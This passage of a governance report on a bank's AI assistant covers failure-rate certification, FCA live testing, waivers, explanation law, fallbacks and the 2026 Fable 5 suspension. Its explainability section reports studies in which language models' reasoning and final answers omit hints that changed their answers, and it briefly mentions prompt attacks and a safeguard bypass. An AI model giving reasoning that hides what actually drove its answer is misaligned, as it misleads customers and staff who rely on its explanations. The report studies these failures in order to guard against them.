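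In the second stage, the developer tests the system against that limit. Levy and Perl use automatic braking as their example. A method called RoMA takes an image in which the car's neural network has correctly recognised a pedestrian and makes many random variations of it, with glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. For each variation, it records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to these figures and estimates how often the network would choose a wrong answer. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin of error. The system receives a certificate only if this total is within the limit.

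Fitting a curve lets the developer estimate the rate of failures too rare to turn up in the test. On networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for researchers to count every failure, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true figures.

The braking example is a proof of concept that doesn't measure a real car's failure rate, and its target looks unattainable. Levy and Perl use aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They calculate their margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample's average can differ from the true one. Even if every sampled image had an estimated failure rate of zero, they would need more than 2 quintillion images to support a one-in-a-billion bound with 99% confidence. At a million images a second, that would take over 70,000 years. The aviation limit is also per hour, whereas the test measures failures per image.

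Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. For the bank's less strict limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.5 million questions, while the simple count of clean trials requires 3,000.

When researchers added typing errors to a language model's input, its confidence scores often didn't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures, but that isn't close enough for a bank with a limit of 0.1%. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the certificate to inputs where the curve fits, such as swapped synonyms, but then it wouldn't cover the typing errors the bank's customers make. The method also needs the model's confidence scores, which an outside provider may not share.

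Even a valid certificate would not cover explainability, fairness, deliberate attacks or inputs outside the certified range, and the developer has to repeat the test after every material update. The exclusion of fairness matters because Levy and Perl weight the risk from each condition by how often it occurs, then add up the results. A total within the limit could therefore hide frequent errors about debt, just as the bank's overall test score could, so the bank would need a separate limit for debt.

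Levy and Perl want the limit to be public before testing starts, and they don't want the developer to choose it. No major jurisdiction has set such limits for AI, but a bank could already follow the same order by having its board set a limit and record it in the minutes before testing. A project team that measured a failure rate of 0.3% would then find it harder to argue that 0.3% had been acceptable all along.

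### Releasing the assistant in stages

Respondents told the FCA that a model's behaviour in live use can differ greatly from its behaviour in validation. A staged release limits how many people could come to harm while the bank finds out. The bank's plan might look like this:

| Stage | Who sees the answers | What the bank learns | Condition for moving on | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Staff only, while people answer the customers | How the assistant handles real questions | No serious failures in 3,000 checked answers | Any serious failure, until the bank has found and fixed the cause |
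| Limited release | 1% of customers, or about 100 queries a day | How customers understand and act on the answers | 3,000 more checked answers within the 0.1% limit, and complaints staff can trace disputed ones | One leak of another customer's details, or too many serious failures |
| Widening | 10% of customers, then half, then all | How the service copes with volume and rare questions | The contact centre can take over at the next volume | The same, or a contact centre that can no longer take over |

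In shadow running, the assistant drafts answers to real questions but no customer receives them, so a bad answer does no harm. The questions are as representative as they can be. However, a customer's second question often depends on the first answer, so the bank learns little about how whole conversations would go.

Limited release fills that gap. At one minute per answer, staff can check each day's 100 answers in under two hours, or 3,000 answers in a month. Leaving out customers in financial difficulty protects them, but the bank then has no evidence about the customers it worries about most. It could keep their questions in shadow running for longer and include these customers later, with staff checking each answer before it is sent.

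The bank should decide before launch what would make it stop, while it has nothing to lose by stopping. If serious failures occur at the 0.1% limit, it should expect three in 3,000 answers. Seven or more would occur by chance in only about one in 30 samples of that size, so the bank could withdraw the assistant at seven. It might stop expanding the rollout at four, when the measured rate is above the limit but could still be due to chance. A single leak of someone's account details should be enough to stop. Somebody on duty must also have the authority to switch the assistant off without calling a meeting.

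A staged launch can also resolve some failed conditions. The contact centre in the opening example could take 4,000 extra queries a day. If the bank limited the assistant to that number and kept other customers on its existing channels, the contact centre would be an adequate fallback. The bank could raise the limit as it trained more staff.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA runs a scheme in which firms test AI on real customers with the regulator's help. It consulted on the idea from April to June 2025 and received 67 responses. Many firms reported what the FCA calls "Proof of Concept (PoC) paralysis", in which a pilot shows technical merit but goes no further. They blamed regulatory uncertainty and a shortage of skills, and some firms didn't want to go first. Respondents also mentioned the cost of validating each model, old computer systems, suppliers that reveal little about their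 models, and confusion over who looks after a model once it is live.

Only 15 of the 67 respondents were regulated firms. The rest included consultancies, AI companies, universities and trade associations, and some sell the kind of help that the scheme makes more attractive. Advai, which now gives the scheme technical support, was one of the respondents. The complaints are plausible and agree with the Smith Institute's account of stalled pilots, but the responses don't show how often each cause stops a launch.

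The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* sets out three phases. In *discovery*, the firm and the regulator discuss the system's purpose, design, governance, suppliers and resilience, and agree on its main risks. In *framework validation*, they examine whether the firm's tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks. In *system testing and evaluation*, the firm runs the system in the live market, measures it against the risks and metrics from the previous phase, and assesses the findings jointly with the regulator. As in Levy and Perl's proposal, the criteria are set before the results are known.

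To join the FCA's live testing, a firm needs a developed proof of concept, some completed tests, a list of AI-specific risks and a plan to launch within months. Towers, who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, writes in *AI Live Testing* (2026) that the regulator tests whole systems instead of foundation models because the risks of an AI use can only be understood in its setting.

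Seven firms joined the first cohort in October 2025: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Their projects covered debt resolution, financial advice and customer engagement, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. The second cohort began testing in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). Its eight members are Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group, which is again taking part through Scottish Widows. They are testing uses such as investment support, credit-score insights, money-laundering detection and payments by AI agents.

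A firm in the scheme still has to make its own go-live decision. The FCA states that the scheme does not cover auditing, technical certification or compliance with other frameworks. The FCA can end a firm's participation at any time, but the firm needs its own rule for withdrawing the system.

The second cohort's tests should finish by the end of December. The FCA originally planned to publish its evaluation at about the same time, but the consultation's web page (FCA, *FS25/5*, 2025) now gives the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation may show which metrics firms found useful and what they changed before launch. It is unlikely to show that live testing prevents harm, because the firms volunteered, the FCA selected them for their readiness, and there was no comparison group. Even if all of them launch safely, they might have done so without live testing.

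### Residual risks and waivers

Some risk will remain even if the assistant meets every condition. For example, the bank might accept up to 10 serious failures a day, the most its 0.1% limit allows. This is a *residual risk*, and the record should give its size, the people who bear it and the person who accepted it. A *waiver* is permission to go live despite missing a condition. If the bank files waivers as residual risks, a reader of the record can't tell which of its own rules the bank has broken.

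Suppose the bank requires complaints staff to trace 95% of sampled answers to a source, and they manage 90%. A waiver might read as follows:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition missed | Staff traced 90% of sampled answers, not 95% |
| Who bears the risk | Customers who dispute an answer that nobody can trace |
| Reason for launching | Most untraced answers concerned branch opening hours |
| Temporary safeguard | A senior complaints handler decides untraceable cases afresh |
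| Limit on use | 1,000 queries a day |
| Person responsible for the repair | Head of complaints |
| Approved by | The executive accountable for customer outcomes |
| Objections | The compliance team wanted a lower limit |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or sooner if the provider changes the model |

Nobody at the bank can waive a legal duty. The FCA may consider waiving or modifying its own requirements for firms in AI Live Testing, but it cannot exempt the Dublin subsidiary from EU law. The bank's internal conditions should be waived only by someone who is senior enough to refuse the project and has no stake in its launch date. The function that set the condition should record its opinion, even if it is overruled. If the remaining risk is greater than the board has agreed to accept, only the board should be able to approve it.

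A written waiver may worry managers who already fear personal blame, because it proves they knew about the problem. But it also proves they considered the problem and limited the damage, so it is probably their best evidence that they took reasonable steps. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), advises firms to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

Expiry dates matter because a bank can get used to a missed condition, especially if nothing goes wrong in the first few months. If the complaints team still can't trace 95% of answers by 31 March, the executive could renew the waiver once, after reviewing the complaints received so far. After that, the bank should fix the tracing, restrict the assistant to questions it can trace, or ask the board to change the condition.

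## When does explaining an AI system work against safety, security or privacy?

Explaining an AI system's output can do harm if the explanation is false, persuades staff to accept a wrong answer, or reveals information whose secrecy protects other people. Insisting on a model that people can understand may also mean accepting a less accurate one. How much these problems matter depends on who receives the explanation and what they will do with it.

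### Four audiences

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a British case study, shows how much the audiences' needs differ. The Alan Turing Institute, the air traffic company NATS and the University of Exeter have trained an AI agent in simulation to recommend turns and altitude changes. The case study describes a hypothetical live trial in which a human controller accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation.

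An air traffic controller has seconds to decide and needs a reason in familiar working terms, such as why this aircraft should turn now. An engineer investigating a strange recommendation needs to know which of the AI agent's goals dominated: staying on route, keeping aircraft apart or avoiding needless commands. A regulator needs evidence that the agent meets the same standards as human controllers. Showing the engineer's explanation on the controller's screen could be dangerous, because reading it would take attention away from the traffic.

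A bank that uses a model to help decide on loans has a similar range of audiences:

| Audience | Task | Useful explanation | Unhelpful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Correct errors and contest the decision | Which personal data counted, and what change would have altered the result | The model's formula |
| Loan officer | Accept or overrule the model | Reasons to doubt this case, such as missing data | A persuasive summary of the model's verdict |
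| Engineer | Find and fix a fault | Logs, version numbers and the influence of each input across many cases | A plain-language letter |
| Regulator | Judge whether the bank controls the model | Error rates by group, test results and records of design decisions | A few well-chosen cases |

Tailoring explanations this way resolves many conflicts with little effort, provided all four versions come from the same record. The letter to the applicant would be false, for example, if it cited low income when the engineer's log showed that the decision was based on the size of the loan.

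### Explanations that don't match the model

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the output. For models that use tabular data, such as credit-scoring models, organisations often use attribution methods, which score how far each input pushed the result up or down. The two best known are SHAP, which averages the effect of adding an input to different combinations of the others, and LIME, which makes small changes to a case and fits a simple formula to the model's responses.

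Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied SHAP and LIME to a credit model built from 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them differently, and LIME's top input came eleventh under SHAP. The direction of an effect also varied between applicants, with income pushing the estimated risk one way in 53% of cases and the other way in the rest. Some of that variation is reasonable, because the same income may be ample for a small loan and too little for a large one. Even so, a standard sentence such as "your income raised your risk" would be wrong for about half the applicants.

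The researchers then passed the four strongest factors in each case to a small language model, which wrote a summary. In the case they audited, an applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount, and the credit model estimated the risk of default at 94%. The summary listed the applicant's age, income and plan to spend the money on a business venture as reasons for the high risk, although the attributions showed that all three lowered it. The summary omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor.

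We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and today's language models are much more capable than the one Pratama and Tseng used. Their remedy is still worth copying because it takes so little effort. Before anyone reads a summary, a program checks that it mentions only the factors supplied, states the direction of each factor's effect correctly and includes the largest factor. If the summary fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead.

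A summary could pass those checks and still mislead the applicant. Previous defaults ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs in the credit model, but only because the lender's own loan grade already took them into account. An applicant refused largely because of an old default might therefore receive an explanation that described the model accurately but omitted the default.

Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison in which the rankings from six methods typically correlated at below 0.5, but notes that such methods often measure different quantities. A better test is to change something and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features inside a language model. SHAP's importance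 scores correlated only weakly with the measured effects, at 0.26 to 0.28, and the directions it assigned to those effects showed no detectable correlation with the measured directions.

Language models can also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, a faithful chain of thought would mention the professor.

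In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 openly available models. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. Work from 2025 had found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 75% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. A second way of judging the same cases raised the overall rate to 83%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, and newer models have since appeared, but every model tested sometimes failed to acknowledge the hint that had changed its answer.

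A bank's customers would usually see only the final answer, which mentioned the hint less often than the reasoning did. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned it about 88% of the time and the final answer only 29%. For one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which analysed the same experiment, found that in 55% of cases the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't.

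The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a model that answered "no" to two logically opposite questions and gave plausible reasoning both times. More encouragingly, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length reported the influence of such hints much more reliably than other models did.

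A provider can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by inserting an error into the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does. A deployer often can't edit a hosted model's reasoning, but it can change the documents and questions it sends.

### Explanations that win too much trust

Even a faithful explanation can make people less careful. In a preregistered trial, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's verdict alone or with a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

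| Display | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16% (95% confidence interval from no effect to a 33% increase). They did so by making people agree with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was usually right. They didn't measurably help people spot its mistakes. A participant who accepted all of the AI's advice would have scored 75%, higher than the average score in any of the four groups.

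Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with the verdict alone, the fullest display led people to reject good advice about seven fewer times per 100 decisions and to accept bad advice two more times, although the increase could be due to chance. On those figures, the display does more harm than good if accepting bad advice is over 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. At the bank, an employee who rejects a good draft from the assistant wastes a few minutes, while one who sends bad advice about debt could do a customer far more harm.

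Other experiments suggest that the reader's background matters. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 76% of the public's. When the AI explained its suggestion with written reasoning alone, there was no longer a detectable difference between the two groups, so fluent reasoning may have reduced the benefit of the tutors' expertise.

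*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that written explanations led people with no experience of AI to switch to a wrong suggestion 73% of the time, compared with 37% for experienced people. The experienced group switched to correct suggestions 51% of the time, so they showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. However, bar charts misled them 59% of the time. A bank that tested its explanations on its own data scientists would learn little about how new contact-centre staff would use them.

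Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations didn't improve it further on average. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that an explanation will make human oversight work. It has to test the staff and the AI together, with known errors mixed into the AI's outputs, and count how many errors the staff catch, because an overall accuracy figure would not have shown the most worrying column in the table above.

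For such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 44% to 35%, the bank would need staff to judge about 530 wrong drafts with each display. It could reserve these tests for serious subjects such as debt and fraud. For less serious subjects, it could make approval slightly harder, for instance by having staff note their own answer before they see the assistant's. Such measures reduce over-reliance but take more effort.

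### The legal right to an explanation

EU law does not let an organisation avoid these problems by giving no explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-data company, rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The full judgment, reproduced by the legal database BAILII, records that the Austrian court suspected this was untrue. The score she received showed very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite.

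The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" makes it a legal matter whether the explanation is faithful to what the system did. If the two results did differ, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why.

The ruling requires less technical detail than many companies feared. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave to each factor and a list of other scores. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. It may be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different personal data. For example, a lender could say that it would have approved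 the loan if the applicant had asked for €8,000 instead of €10,000.

The AI Act adds a second right, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives its text as amended in July 2026. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most categories of stand-alone high-risk system, but only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

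The GDPR right in the Austrian case concerned a decision based solely on automated processing. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" an AI system's output, so it appears to apply when an employee refuses a loan after reading the model's score. The bank's Dublin subsidiary can't avoid both rights by having a person approve whatever the model recommends.

It is less clear when Article 86 begins to matter. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the delay to December 2027 covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of the delayed sections, so a company could argue that no system is yet high-risk. The subsidiary would be unwise to rely on that argument, since it needs a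 working process for GDPR requests anyway.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer federation BEUC, proposes going further than the Act. It calls for deployers to offer explanations without waiting for a request, and to include enough detail for people to recognise possible breaches of the Act, including whether anyone properly validated the system. This is a campaigner's proposal, but the subsidiary could easily offer explanations unprompted by putting the main reasons in every refusal letter.

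### Trade secrets, other people's data and fraud rules

A detailed explanation can reveal how a company's model works, personal data about the people whose records were used to build it, and the rules it uses to catch fraud. Many explanations together may be harmful even if each one is harmless alone. A security team will therefore want to limit detail that the explainability team would like to publish.

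When a company argues that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

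The same arrangement can work inside an organisation. The bank could let its validators inspect the complete credit model in a controlled environment, keep a record of what each person viewed, and give applicants only the factors in their own case. Contracts should also give the bank's regulator access to the provider's records, since a provider may refuse to share them with the bank.

Fraud rules are harder to explain safely because the person asking may be the fraudster. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes that the AI Act's high-risk category for credit assessment excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Article 86 is therefore unlikely to cover most of them. The GDPR right could still apply if software alone made a decision with serious consequences for a customer. If a bank's software blocked a payment, the bank could tell the customer which payment it had stopped,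 how to prove the payment was genuine and how to reach a person. Fraud investigators and the regulator would see the rule that caused the block.

The customer assistant should have no access to the fraud rules. Instructing it to keep them secret is weaker protection, because an attacker may get a language model to ignore its instructions but can't extract information the model doesn't have.

### Does a transparent model have to be less accurate?

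One way to avoid unfaithful explanations is to use a model whose workings people can read directly. The usual objection is that such models are less accurate. Researchers often compare models by their AUC. For a model that predicts loan defaults, for example, this is the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a random person who defaults than to a random person who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

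In the largest of the recent tests, using a transparent model hardly reduced accuracy. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. Their transparent model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate curve for the effect of each input and some pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best of nine alternatives. Removing two inputs that reflected an earlier diagnosis had a much larger effect, lowering every model's AUC by about 0.05.

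Transparency also helped the researchers see why the model detected 89% of men's heart attacks but only 75% of women's. By editing the curves and adjusting the scores for each sex, they reduced the gap to about one percentage point. However, setting a separate threshold for each sex worked about as well, even on an opaque model.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) likewise reports an inspectable model whose accuracy on 55 datasets was within 0.2% of its opaque counterpart's. But in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and the transparent one 0.900, which means the opaque model ranked the positive case above the negative one in about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs.

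The loss was much larger in Pratama and Tseng's credit data, where logistic regression, a simple transparent method, had an AUC of 0.866 and their complex model 0.954. Out of 6,517 applications, logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 good applicants and missed 473 defaults, while the complex model wrongly flagged 40 and missed 364. That difference is large enough to matter to a lender. But Pratama and Tseng didn't try an explainable boosting machine, so they may have overstated how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model. Their complex model also caught only six more defaults than a random forest, a standard opaque method, so much of its complexity added very little.

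A bank can't know in advance which transparent model will work best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into two groups, such as loans that default and loans that are repaid. The bank should test several on data from its own past applicants and ask the builders of any opaque model to show how many decisions it would improve.

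If the improvement is small, the bank should choose the transparent model. If it is large, the bank could keep the opaque model under a recorded waiver of its internal explainability condition, approved like any other waiver. In return, it should test outcomes more thoroughly. For example, it could compare predicted and actual defaults for each group of borrowers every month and have staff reassess refusals close to the threshold. The waiver wouldn't affect applicants' legal right to an explanation.

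All these comparisons concern tabular data. No transparent model can yet do what the customer assistant's language model does, so the realistic alternative is a menu of fixed answers.

### How the assistant should explain a fee

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant why the bank charged a £12 fee. The assistant can quote the fee policy and write a fluent account of how it reached its answer. The bank should show customers the policy but not the account, because the account may leave out what influenced the answer.

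The customer would get the rule, the transaction that triggered the fee and a way to reach a person. Complaints staff would also see which passages the assistant looked up and which version of the model answered. Engineers would have the full log, minus any personal details they don't need, and the regulator could see how often the explanations passed the bank's tests.

The bank can check whether the assistant used the policy by running the test from its assurance case, with a changed fee in a copy of the policy. Suppose it does this for 200 answers that staff have traced to a passage, and 184 of the new answers give the changed fee. In the other 16 (8%), the figure must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the model's training data.

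This would make the bank's waiver too generous. The waiver recorded that staff could trace 90% of sampled answers, but if 8% of those traces are false, only about 83% of the answers have a genuine trace. The bank could fix most of the problem by having ordinary software copy each fee from the policy into the answer, so that the language model never supplies the number. Staff could handle any fee questions that still failed the test.

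## When does keeping a service running conflict with keeping it safe and approved?

If the bank's assistant starts quoting wrong fees, switching it off stops the wrong answers at once, but thousands of customers a day then have to reach the bank some other way. The bank could keep the service running with a different model, but its safety and compliance teams may never have approved that model. The bank has to choose quickly, often without knowing how long the fault will last.

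### How wrong is too wrong?

The FCA's *Building operational resilience* sets an impact tolerance at the first point where disruption to a service would cause intolerable harm to consumers or put market integrity at risk. The PRA's *Impact tolerances* requires a bank to express every tolerance as a length of time, but lets it add another measure, such as the number of transactions interrupted.

Shelby's idea of treating a service as failed once its answers are wrong enough would make correctness one of these measures. The FCA's test is harm to consumers, and bad advice can harm a customer as much as an outage can. This answers the objection a firm could raise, that the rules concern disruption and a running service isn't disrupted.

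The bank might set two tolerances for its assistant: no more than a day without answers, and no more than 50 customers seriously misled by a single fault. The second also limits how long the bank can take to notice a fault. If an update made 1% of the 10,000 daily answers seriously wrong, the assistant would mislead 50 people in 12 hours. At 5%, it would take less than two and a half hours. The bank's weekly test would be too slow to catch either fault in time.

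A correctness tolerance can also be too strict. Suppose staff check 100 answers a day and switch the assistant off at the first serious failure. Even if its failure rate were at the accepted limit of 0.1%, they would switch it off about once every ten days, and customers would have to queue each time. Shelby doesn't discuss false alarms. Staff could reduce them by checking several hundred more answers immediately after a first failure and withdrawing the assistant only if those reveal a pattern.

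### A fallback that exists only on paper

Switching off a failing assistant helps only if customers can then get answers elsewhere. According to Shelby, "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A human fallback needs enough staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise it often. If any of this is missing, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the AI system as having none, even if the register lists one. The same test applies to human oversight, which firms routinely cite as their protection against AI failure.

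Staffing a complete fallback is expensive. If each query takes a staff member six minutes, 10,000 queries take 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. The contact centre handled 4,000 queries in the bank's rehearsal, but on a day when many staff were ill it might have only 38 people to spare. They could handle about 3,000 queries, leaving 7,000 waiting. Keeping another 87 people in reserve would use up much of what the assistant saves. Shelby gives no costs, but many firms will probably pay for a partial fallback and decide which customers get it first.

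Competence is harder to check than staffing levels. Contact-centre staff who see only the unusual cases the assistant passes on may forget the ordinary fee rules, and may look them up with a tool that runs on the same model. A useful rehearsal would therefore take place on a busy weekday, with every tool from the model's provider switched off.

If an AI system can't have a fallback, Shelby suggests that the firm send all the system's requests through its own interface and avoid features that only one provider offers. Engineers can then connect another model without rebuilding the service, but the interface doesn't show that the other model is safe.

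### Stopping or carrying on

Some systems are safest when they are off. A parked driverless taxi can't run anyone over, and its passengers can usually travel another way. Habli and colleagues mention the suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023 after injuries to pedestrians. Even a taxi has to pull over before it stops, so its designers have to make stopping safe too.

Other systems cause harm when they are unavailable. If the wildfire-detection service raised too many false alarms, fire crews would probably be better off with alerts marked as unreliable and checked by a person than with no alerts.

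A bank can't safely switch off its transaction-monitoring model, because it would then have to either delay payments, leaving some customers unable to pay their rent, or let payments through unchecked, which helps fraudsters. This is a strong reason to keep the old rules engine working as a backup. The customer assistant is easier to stop, but a customer whose card has just been stolen still needs to reach somebody.

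Under the UK FCA's *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements*, a firm must be able to stay within its impact tolerance, but it should generally not do so if this would increase the risk of harm to its clients or break another regulatory duty. The bank therefore shouldn't leave a harmful assistant running to meet its one-day limit. A firm can sometimes resume a reduced service instead. The guidance is less helpful when stopping the service would also harm clients.

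Stopping only part of a service can avoid much of this conflict. Suppose all the wrong answers concern overdrafts, the subject of 500 queries a day. The bank could send those queries to the contact centre, which has the capacity to handle them, and leave the assistant to answer the rest. But if the software that sorts the queries missed one overdraft question in ten, the assistant would still answer 50 a day. And if the bank didn't yet know which subjects the fault affected, it would be safer to stop the whole assistant until it did.

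An organisation needs more time to stop using an AI system that is deeply embedded in its operations. In February 2026, during a dispute over military uses of AI, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using the AI company Anthropic's technology immediately. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (PBS) reports that the Pentagon got six months to do so because the technology was already part of military platforms. A deployer that plans to switch a system off if something goes wrong needs to find out how long that would take.

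### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released a language model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the model for every customer to be sure of complying. It also disabled a related model, Mythos 5, but its other models kept working. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

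The companies that offered Fable 5 in their own products had to react the same day or the next:

- GitHub (2026), which hosts programmers' code, suspended the model throughout its Copilot assistant and told users that other Claude models were still available.
- GitLab, a competitor, had users who selected Fable 5 in its chat tool and got an error. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident record, shows that they could choose another model by hand and that GitLab's fix was to remove Fable 5 from its systems.
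- Vercel, a cloud company that connects customers to many models, suspended access for all of them. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told them that the company didn't know if or when the model would return.

All three companies left users to choose a replacement. Programmers can manage this because they pick models from a menu and can test the code they get back, but a bank customer asking about a fee can do neither. The companies also didn't report how many people lost access or how well the replacements worked, so their notices don't show how much quality suffered.

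The government had acted for security reasons, but the withdrawal also took a tool away from people who repair software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order. They had a commercial interest in AI, but they were probably right that stopping a system can create one security risk while reducing another.

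The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Jerilyn Zheng of Vercel (2026) told customers that Fable 5 was the same model with updated safety classifiers, which are programs that check for misuse. Zheng warned that routine coding requests might trigger the classifiers and advised customers to set up a fallback model. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Anthropic now sent some blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

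A firm that tested Fable 5 in early June and reconnected it in July would have been running a system it hadn't tested, because some requests would have been newly refused and others sent to a different model. Approval should lapse when a provider withdraws a model, and the firm should retest the model before using it again.

### Switching to a reserve model

Suppose the bank's main model has answered 3,000 test questions without a serious failure, and its reserve model only 300. At 95% confidence, the upper limits on their failure rates are about 0.1% and 1%. The reserve may be just as good, but the bank can't yet show it. If the reserve answered the 7,000 queries the contact centre couldn't take, it might seriously mislead up to 70 customers a day, compared with up to seven for the main model.

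The right choice depends on how long the main model is unavailable. If queries arrive evenly over 24 hours, about 1,250 would come in during a three-hour outage. The contact centre could answer about 375 of them, and most of the other 875 customers could probably wait. But in a 19-day withdrawal like Fable 5's, 133,000 queries would go unanswered. The bank won't know at the start how long an outage will last, so it could wait four hours and then bring in the reserve for routine subjects, while staff take the questions about debt, fraud and bereavement.

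It would be better to test the reserve to the same standard beforehand. At one minute per answer, checking 2,700 more answers takes 45 hours, or just over a week's work for one person. The bank can easily do that in a quiet month, but not during a three-hour outage. Planned withdrawals usually leave enough time for the checks. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) gave Copilot users a month's notice that it would withdraw six models and suggested a replacement for each.

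Tests must also show whether the reserve model is good enough for the particular job. In March 2026, after Trump's order, the US State Department moved its internal chatbot from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's data ended in May 2024, while a source said Claude's ended in June 2025. The chatbot stayed available but lost about 13 months of knowledge. The bank's assistant would lose less because it looks up current documents, provided the reserve reads them as reliably as the main model does.

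Legal approval may not carry over from one model to another either. According to GitHub, Anthropic kept customers' requests to Fable 5 and its replies for up to 30 days to check for misuse, but kept no such data for the other Claude models in Copilot. If the bank had told customers that its provider stored nothing, switching to a model with Fable 5's terms would make that statement false. The compliance team has to review the reserve model's contract and data handling before anyone needs it.

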